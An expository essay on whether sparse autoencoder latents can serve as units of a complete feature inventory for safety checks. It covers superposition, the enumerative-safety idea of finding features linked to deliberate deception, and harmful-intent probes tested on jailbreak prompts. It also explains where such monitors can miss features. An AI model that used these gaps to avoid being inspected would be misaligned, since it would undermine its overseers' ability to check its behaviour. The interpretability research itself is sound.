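# Whether sparse linear directions are the right units for a feature inventory

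## What a feature inventory is and what it assumes

A feature inventory is a list meant to contain every feature of a neural network. A feature is a property or variable that the network itself represents, such as the language of a text or the mention of a dog in it. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs by studying its internal numbers as well as its behaviour. Some researchers in the field hope that a complete inventory could let people check an AI model by looking through its features for dangerous ones.

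Each entry in a feature inventory usually corresponds to one direction in the space of the network's internal states, and only a few entries are active at a time. Describing the inventory this way assumes several things about how networks hold information.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and researchers look for features in that space.

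Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions. In "the dog lost its collar", attention can carry information about the dog to the position of "its". The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

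Each part adds its output to a running vector at that position, called the residual stream, so later layers receive the sum of the initial token vector and everything earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a prediction of the next token.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so they make poor entries for a feature inventory even though they are easy to count. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Individual coordinates in the residual stream mean even less, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates.

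### Directions, superposition and interference

This is why researchers turned from neurons to directions. A direction is a fixed unit vector in activation space, and an activation has one number along it, its projection. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction wᵢ and the activation h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by the strength fᵢ of its feature:

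h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations have this form. It requires only the step from a feature's strength to the activation to be linear. The feature itself can be a complicated function of the text, such as whether the text is in French.

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another, but if they only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, active features cause errors in the readings of others, which is called interference.

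The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The features could be "in French", "mentions a dog" and "contains computer code". Each direction's projection onto either of the others is −0.5. To read the features back, we project the activation onto each direction and apply a ReLU. The first and last rows below come from the survey, and the middle rows apply the same arithmetic to two features at once.

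| Active features (strength) | Activation | Projections on w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (1) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French (1), dog (1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French (1), dog (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three (1 each) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose three features are stored in two dimensions as unit directions 120 degrees apart, and each is read by projecting the activation onto its direction and applying a ReLU. When one feature is active, the readings are exact, because the interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active at equal strength, each reading is half the true value, and if one is at most half as strong as the other, its reading is zero. When all three are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as when none are. Rearranging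 the directions can't reduce the total squared overlap, because for d unit directions in m dimensions it is at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. Here that minimum is 1.5, which the triangle reaches.

So the scheme is useful only when features are rarely active together. If each feature is active at one position in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair is active together at one position in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of this sparsity in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per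 cent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

How much we can recover also depends on how we read the activation. In the triangle, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same activation. Someone who knows that at least one feature is off can rule out the second and recover both strengths in full, where the projections gave 0.5. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, uses this principle to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Bricken and colleagues were wary of using its stronger methods on networks, since a powerful enough search could extract features from an activation that the network's next layer cannot read.

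### How a sparse autoencoder produces the list

Unlike in the toy example, nobody knows in advance what the directions in a trained language model are, or how many there are. Elhage and colleagues described three possible approaches: train models that have no superposition, find the directions in ordinary models after training, or combine the two.

Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but gave up the approach because the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. This happens because training favours a lower loss, which a mixed neuron can provide. Suppose a model has one neuron, either on or off, to represent four equally common features that never coincide and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter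 of the time and must otherwise split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

That left the search for directions after the fact, and the tool that Bricken and colleagues used for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small separate network with one hidden layer, and it processes an activation h in four steps:

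1. It subtracts a constant vector b from h.
2. The encoder, a matrix with one row per entry in the dictionary, turns the result into one number per entry and adds a learned offset to each.
3. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. What remains are the activation values z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on.
4. The decoder multiplies each value by that entry's direction dᵢ, sums the results and adds b back, which gives the reconstruction ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

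Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss small over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, which pushes most values to zero. The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction coarser. Later designs often replace the activity penalty with a hard rule, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest values. The researcher also chooses the number of entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) scaled the method to a far larger model.

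An entry in such a dictionary is a latent. It has one direction and one activation value, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues keep the two words apart because the method has yet to establish that latents match features. The triangle shows how they can differ. Suppose each feature is either off or at strength 1, and at most two are on together. There are then six possible nonzero activations, evenly spaced around a circle: three from single features and three from pairs. An SAE with six latents, one for each point, can reconstruct every point exactly with a single latent active at value 1. (The encoder only has to double each projection and subtract 1. Neighbouring points have a projection of 0.5 on each other, which becomes zero.) Latents for the three features alone would incur at least twice the penalty on every pair. The loss therefore favours a dictionary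 in which half of the latents correspond to two features occurring together rather than to any single feature.

### The enumerative-safety proposal

Enumerative safety is the strategy of showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking them. Elhage and colleagues describe it when discussing why superposition matters. They want a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and they suggest that the ability to enumerate all its features would be a promising tool. Researchers could then make statements of the form "for every feature of this model". They might also catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for, since the list would in a sense cover everything the network does.

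Elhage and colleagues suggest checking that no feature related to deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, where a circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Looking for the absence of any deception feature would be the wrong test, because a model that represents the world will presumably represent deception too, for example to follow a detective story. Someone carrying out the check would have to list the features, interpret them, trace where each one leads, and show that none leads to the behaviour in question.

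"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that listing a network's features and undoing superposition are equivalent problems. If a network has no superposition and its features line up with its neurons, one can list the features by listing the neurons. Conversely, someone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to unfold the activations, with high probability, into those of a larger network in which each feature has its own neuron.

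Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea twice in the following year. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), he described the goal as being able to say that a model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. His best guess at how to get there was to claim that the model has no features that take part in deliberately doing X. He named scale and superposition as obstacles. He was fairly optimistic about scale, but superposition means that a feature that activates very rarely could lie along a direction nobody has examined.

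Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, says ordinary testing falls short because machine learning usually works with averages over a distribution of inputs, while the worry is about the worst case and about inputs unlike those in the tests. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and says the research direction has a significant chance of not working.

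### Six assumptions

For a list of SAE latents to do the work that the proposal requires, six things have to hold, at least approximately.

1. **Each item is one-dimensional.** A feature occupies a single direction, and one number, its strength, says everything about its current value. The format of the SAE builds this in, as a latent has one direction and one activation value.

2. **Contributions add and are read linearly.** The activation is the sum of the features' contributions, and a later layer can pick a feature out by projecting on a direction. Elhage and colleagues expect this because most of a network's arithmetic is linear: a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in one step. "Read linearly" has to leave room for a ReLU after the projection. When two features share one dimension with opposite signs, Shi and colleagues calculate that a purely linear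 reading explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, whereas with a ReLU the share approaches 100 per cent as they become rarer.

3. **Few items are active at once.** Without this, interference swamps the readings, and the SAE has no grounds for choosing one decomposition over another. The assumption is plausible for very specific features. Olah guesses that he himself comes up in perhaps one in a hundred million tokens of text, or one in a billion, and language models know who he is.

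4. **Each item sits at one place in the network.** Researchers train an SAE on activations from one site, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and it processes one token position at a time. A model with 50 layers then has 50 dictionaries. Pooling them gives an inventory only if a feature is fully present at some site, as opposed to being spread over several or built up gradually.

5. **The model computes with these items.** The SAE's loss depends on the activation alone and takes no account of what later layers do with it. The safety argument, however, is about circuits, and so needs the latents to be the quantities that pass through them. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

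6. **The list is finite, complete and settled.** It has an end, it leaves nothing out, and another training run or a larger dictionary would produce the same entries. Olah's worry about rare features concerns completeness. Whether the list is settled is a separate matter, and a pressing one given that the researcher decides how many latents there are.

These assumptions can fail separately. Elhage and colleagues distinguish decomposability from linearity, and consider decomposability more important. Decomposability means that activations can be described in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Linearity means that features correspond to directions. If assumption 1 or 2 were false, an inventory might still be possible, but its entries would take a different form.

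### Three meanings of "right unit"

Whether directions are the right units depends on what they are needed for, and researchers use "the right units" to describe at least three different achievements.

The most modest sense of "right" is reconstruction. A set of units is right in this sense if a few of them, added together, closely match the activation, or match it closely enough that the model behaves as before when a researcher replaces the original with the reconstruction. Whether units meet this standard depends on assumptions 1 to 3. This sense is also the easiest to measure, since the SAE's training loss largely measures it.

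Using an inventory to explain a network requires more, because the units have to be the steps of the computation, which brings in assumptions 4 and 5. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Bricken and colleagues ask that the effects of changing a latent on later layers be consistent with the description of when it is active. The highest of Shi and colleagues' six levels of evidence is stricter, and says that an account in terms of features should predict the effects, inside the model and on its behaviour, of changes that were not used to construct the account.

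A safety check is in one respect less demanding than a full explanation, because it can tolerate a muddled account of French grammar as long as it gets deception right. It is more demanding in that it has to hold on inputs no one has sampled, so it depends on assumption 6 in a way that the other two uses do not. A latent that misses its feature in one case out of a thousand may be useless as a guarantee even if it is excellent for reconstruction.

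The dictionary of six latents for the triangle achieves perfect reconstruction. But if a later layer detects "in French" by projecting on w₁, the latent for French and dog together doesn't correspond to any step in that computation. A monitor attached to the latent for French alone would read zero on every French text that mentions a dog.

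## The evidence for sparse one-dimensional features

Researchers have looked for directions in language models by reading properties from activations, changing activations and observing the output, and rebuilding activations from a learned dictionary. A direction can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### What probes, steering and dictionaries can show

A linear probe classifies an activation h by checking whether the projection w·h is above a threshold. Researchers fit the direction w and the threshold to activations from labeled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the probe also does well on new texts, the property is readable along that direction. Success on the training texts alone would prove little, because in 4,000 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,001 points, whatever their labels.

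The fact that a probe can read a concept from a direction does not show that the model uses that direction as a unit. Suppose a model represents violence and fraud along two orthogonal directions, which later layers read separately. A probe for harmful requests could learn the direction halfway between them and classify every example correctly, even though no step in the model's computation uses that direction.

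Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activation and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run. If the output changes as predicted, later layers are sensitive to the direction, which a probe cannot establish. But many directions will pass this test. If a later layer projects the activation onto w, adding αd changes the result by α(w·d), which is zero only when d is exactly perpendicular to w. A direction 45 degrees away from w has 71 per cent of the effect of w itself, and a larger α makes up the difference. Ablation, which sets a latent to zero where it is naturally active, at least keeps the change to a size that occurs in ordinary runs.

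When a dictionary reconstructs activations well, a few directions at a time are enough to approximate them. Those directions may still not be the model's own, as the six-latent dictionary for the triangle illustrated.

The best evidence therefore combines methods. If an SAE latent is active on a recognisable kind of text, and changing it affects the output in a matching way, the second finding is an independent check on the first, because the SAE was trained only on activations.

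### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made this case in 2023 for their one-layer transformer. Their most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the latent is barely active to 98 per cent where its value is above 5. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. Fixing latents at high values made the model generate text that matched the latents' interpretations.

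No neuron does the same job as the Arabic-script latent. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and the script appeared there only once. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, and its SAE contained a latent whose activity correlated with the original Arabic-script latent's at 0.91. Latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew had counterparts with correlations of 0.92, and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had a counterpart at 0.85.

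The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to check, so they also examined a broader sample. One of them scored the interpretability of latents and neurons, at both weak and strong activations, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis at all. As a control, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the resulting activations. This SAE produced many latents for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The structure in the original dictionary therefore did not come from the text alone.

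When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real MLP activations, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent. These results are strong, but a one-layer model is a favourable case. Its MLP output goes almost directly to the next-token prediction, so a latent's effects are nearly linear. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this makes linear features more likely than in deeper models.

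### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) addressed that concern by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

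Many latents were far more abstract than those for scripts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code, including a misspelt variable name in Python and similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to misspellings in English prose. Raising it on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

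The most informative test used a prompt that required a chain of inference, asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers ablated each active latent to measure how much that latent favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little. This supports the claim that the latents are steps in a computation, since all of them relate to Bryant but only those relevant to the question had large effects.

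Looking only at the most active latents would have missed much of this, because the California latent was the 97th most active across the prompt. Templeton and colleagues also called the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, ablation identified mostly latents tied to the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. About 65 per cent of that SAE's latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

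The two studies showed that an unsupervised method can find directions with recognisable meanings and effects that match those meanings, first in a tiny model and then in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from March 2024. Work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on how typical these successes are and whether simpler methods work as well.

### The replication on Llama 3.1

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3 Sonnet, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with publicly available SAEs. Each of the model's 32 layers had its own SAE with about 32,000 latents.

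Tests supported the basic findings. A latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unmodified and with coffee when steered using this latent. Latents for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their descriptions suggested.

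Other latents did not match their descriptions, which a language model had written from samples of text that activated each latent. One labelled as representing references to coffee responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". These cases are stronger evidence against the labels than against the directions. The "coff" latent was consistent in both activation and effect, so it may well be a one-dimensional feature, though not the one its label describes. Inaccurate labels would still be a problem for a safety check, because people inspecting millions of latents would have to rely on the labels.

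Five latents in the same layer had descriptions related to coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to fit each description and measured how all five latents responded. The latent with the matching description was the most active on only two of the five lists.

Steering was also hard to control. With a latent for tennis at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at strength 6. Each comparison used one fixed random seed and 70 tokens of output, so a single switch of sport could be due to chance. The researchers say their examples are not representative. The replication confirms that well-behaved latents exist outside Anthropic's models and that misleading ones are easy to find, but it does not show how common either kind is.

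### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A fairer measure of a dictionary is whether it does a useful task better than a simpler tool. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison for detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, from the model's activations at layer 20.

They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as listing synonyms for its key words. They expected probes built from a few SAE latents to perform best on the new datasets, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

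A linear probe on the full activation generalized better than probes on SAE latents. It scored 0.999 on the new data, where the score is the probability that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, with every latent available, also scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activation, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

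This result counts against the dictionary much more than against linearity, because the best-performing method also uses a linear direction. Projecting the activation onto that single direction recovered information about harmful intent under new conditions. The SAE did not represent the direction as one latent or as a small combination of latents that generalised.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The SAE may have learned the relevant features badly or missed some of them. Alternatively, the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many features and the absence of such a feature from the SAE is correct. That would still be awkward for enumerative safety, because the inventory would have no entry for the property a checker most wants to find. A commenter on the post suggested predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will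 refuse, as a test closer to the model's own concepts.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion over a wider range of datasets. SAE probes sometimes performed best on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The paper also cites positive results from earlier work that used SAE latents to remove bias from a classifier, though it notes that such studies examine single examples and vary in the rigour of their comparisons.

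SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A latent for question marks showed that only the harmless requests contained questions, which would otherwise have given the probes a shortcut. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* likewise describes SAEs as good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worse than probes and simple steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. After getting their results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

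### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing dictionary is due to a poor method or to the linear representation hypothesis being false. To separate these explanations, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations for which the hypothesis is true by construction. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and sparsity.

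When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9 per cent, so the task was possible. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four kinds explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore be mostly wrong even when its explained variance is in this range, where Templeton and colleagues' minimum of 65 per cent also lies, and the omission of rare features matters most for safety.

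Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations, mainly from the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with baselines that fixed the directions or the encoder at random values, or kept each direction close to a random starting point. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted changes to the model's output, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

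The comparison with loosely constrained directions is less damning than it sounds, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even so, the standard scores barely distinguish such a latent from an unconstrained one. High interpretability and steering scores show that a direction is related to something the model represents, but not that it is the right direction.

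### Latents that are active much of the time

The case for an SAE also depends on few features being active at once. In practice many latents are dense, usually defined as active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Ronge and colleagues found some that were active on more than 90 per cent of tokens, including one labelled as references to climate change that was active on 96.67 per cent.

Dense latents come from something in the residual stream, not from SAE training alone. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* by deleting the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new SAE on what remained. If training alone produced dense latents, the new SAE should have developed more of them, but it developed almost none. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not stop dense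 latents from forming.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. One such feature would appear as two entries in an inventory.

Sun and colleagues also identified functions for many dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which is useful at every token. Others promote words that start with a particular letter. One of these was active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Another group helps to regulate how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Removing one of those latents changed this spread far more than removing randomly chosen latents did.

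Another group of directions is harder to inventory because their meaning seems to depend on the text. One opposed pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered along such pairs and asked a language model which side each continuation resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the model rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from elsewhere. The researchers suggest that these directions may act as registers that hold whichever idea is current, though they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to interpret. If the directions are registers, no fixed label for them would be correct.

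SAEs can be trained to have fewer dense latents. The usual penalty counts the average number of active latents, so one that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 that are each active on 1 per cent. Smith and colleagues kept this penalty and added a second term based on the square of each latent's frequency. In that term, the single latent counts 50 times as much as the other 50 together. The change removed most of the dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. They warned that the new SAE might divide each dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. The deletion experiment makes this a serious worry, because a dictionary can look sparser even if the model is not.

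Dense features are compatible with the idea that features are directions. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were always active had dimensions of their own. A language model could likewise have separate dimensions for dense features, with the sparse ones sharing the rest. In that case many features are sparse, but not all, and a method designed to find only sparse features will distort the dense ones.

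The distortion can also hide features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a simplified case in which an activation has a constant part along one direction and a varying part spread evenly over many others. Suppose both parts have a typical length of 1 and the varying part covers 100 directions. The activation's projection is then 1 on the constant direction and typically about 0.1 on each of the others. An SAE that has a latent for each direction and sets values below 0.5 to zero will keep the constant part and discard the rest. This leaves a single one-dimensional feature, although all the differences between these activations lie in the 100 discarded dimensions.

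## When a feature cannot be split into single directions

Some properties do not obviously fit the SAE's format of one direction and one number per entry. Hues form a circle, for example, and the days of the week repeat in a cycle. A network could represent such a property as a point in a plane, and specifying that point would take two numbers. The linear representation hypothesis does not define features exactly enough to decide whether the plane holds one feature or two separate one-dimensional ones.

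### Linear does not mean one-dimensional

Olah later described Elhage and colleagues' definition of a linear representation, with one direction for each feature, as confusing. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he explained that it combines two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear" only for the second claim, which consists of two properties:

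- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, their contributions to the activation add up.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature becomes stronger or weaker, its contribution grows or shrinks but keeps its orientation.

A feature can be represented linearly without having a single direction. Suppose a network represents colour as an arrow in a fixed plane, where the angle gives the hue and the length gives the intensity. This representation is two-dimensional, but it is still linear because the arrow adds to the contributions of other features and lengthens as the intensity rises. Scaling does restrict the possible shapes. All points on a ray from the origin must have the same meaning at different intensities, so a change of meaning must move the activation to another ray.

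With the two claims separated, there are three cases:

- A feature is **one-dimensional** if its contribution is always f·w, a single number times a fixed direction.
- It is **multidimensional** if its contribution is V**f**, where **f** is a list of k numbers (two or more) and V is a matrix whose k columns are directions. The contribution stays within a subspace of k dimensions but may occupy only part of it. A helix, for example, is a curve, so one number fixes a position on it, yet it extends through three dimensions.
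- Its representation is **nonlinear** if one cannot read the feature's value by projecting the activation onto any fixed direction or small subspace.

Olah considers linearity the more fundamental of the two claims. If multidimensional features exist, he expects most interpretability methods to carry over with little change. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. He also considers a third requirement, that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's intensity. This follows from the other two requirements when features are one-dimensional and well separated, but it may not hold for a multidimensional feature, because neighbouring points are nearly parallel and a projection that detects one also responds to the other. He is not confident that this requirement belongs in the definition.

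### Reducible and irreducible features

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, but it would be pointless to call "in French" and "mentions a dog" a single two-dimensional feature just because we can write their strengths as a pair. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test to exclude such cases. An early version of their paper prompted Olah's note. They agree that the features they study are linear in his sense, and their title means only that each of these features occupies a subspace with more than one dimension.

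They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set, and call it active on that set. The test concerns how these lists are distributed over the inputs where the feature is active. We may rotate the coordinates, shift the origin, and then divide the list into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation and shift meets at least one of two conditions:

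1. **It is separable.** The two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of a place as an example.
2. **It is a mixture.** The distribution is a weighted sum of two that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b). Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed and only one breed present at a time.

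If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible. Rotation matters because a poor choice of axes can make independent features look dependent. For example, the coordinates of a tilted bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points are correlated, but rotating the axes to line up with the cloud makes them independent.

### Four seasons and seven weekdays

Suppose a network places the four seasons, all equally common, at the corners of a square: spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). In these coordinates the two numbers are dependent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0.

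Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. Each season has a coordinate of 0.71 or −0.71 on each axis, and all four combinations of signs are equally common, so the coordinates are independent. They even have natural meanings. One is positive in spring and summer, when days are longer than nights, and the other is positive in summer and autumn, when days are getting shorter. An inventory could list these as two yes-or-no features and lose nothing. (The square is also a mixture in the original coordinates, because spring and autumn use only the first axis, and summer and winter use only the second.)

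Seven weekdays at the corners of a regular heptagon are not separable, meaning that no choice of axes makes their two coordinates independent. If the coordinates were independent, every value of the first would occur with every value of the second, and the points would form a rectangular grid. But the corners of a heptagon lie on a circle, and a line crosses a circle at most twice, so each row and column could contain at most two points. The grid could therefore have at most four points, too few for seven weekdays. The same argument applies to twelve months on a circle, and it holds however often each day or month occurs.

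The same fact rules out splitting the feature into parts that never occur together. If two coordinates were never both nonzero, every point would lie on one of two perpendicular lines, but two lines can pass through at most four of the seven weekdays.

### Why the strict definition needs graded indices

The formula for a mixture is looser than this verbal description. If the origin is shifted so that b = 0 on the line through Monday and Tuesday, two sevenths of the distribution lie on that line and five sevenths lie elsewhere, with no overlap. If the formula applies to isolated points at all, the heptagon therefore counts as a mixture. So does any other finite set of points in a plane that do not all lie on one line, because a line through just one of them is enough.

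Real activations create the opposite problem. Noise spreads each point into a small cloud, so no exact line contains a positive share of the distribution, and nothing counts as a mixture under the strict definition, not even the dog breeds. Exact independence is just as unlikely in a finite sample of text. The strict definition reduces too much when the points are exact and too little when they are noisy, so in practice two indices are used to measure how close a feature comes to each condition.

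The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(**f**) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one part from knowing the other, and it is zero if they are independent. For the seasons, it is 1 bit on the original axes and 0 after the turn, so the index is 0. For the weekdays, the best rotation has one axis pointing at a day, say Monday. The other six days then form three pairs with equal readings on that axis. The second axis has a different reading for every day, so it fully determines the first, and their mutual information is 1.95 bits.

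The ε-mixture index measures how much of the distribution fits into a thin band:

M_ε(**f**) = max P(|**v**·**f** + c| < ε√E[(**v**·**f** + c)²])

The maximum is over all orientations **v** and offsets c of the band's centre line. The band extends on each side of that line by a fraction ε of the points' root-mean-square distance from it, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A higher score means the feature is more like a mixture. In an example from the blog post *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a feature that uses mostly one direction on 60 per cent of tokens and mostly another on the remaining 40 per cent scores about 0.6. By the same calculation, the seasons score 0.5, the weekdays 2/7 (about 0.29), and points spread evenly around a circle about 0.22.

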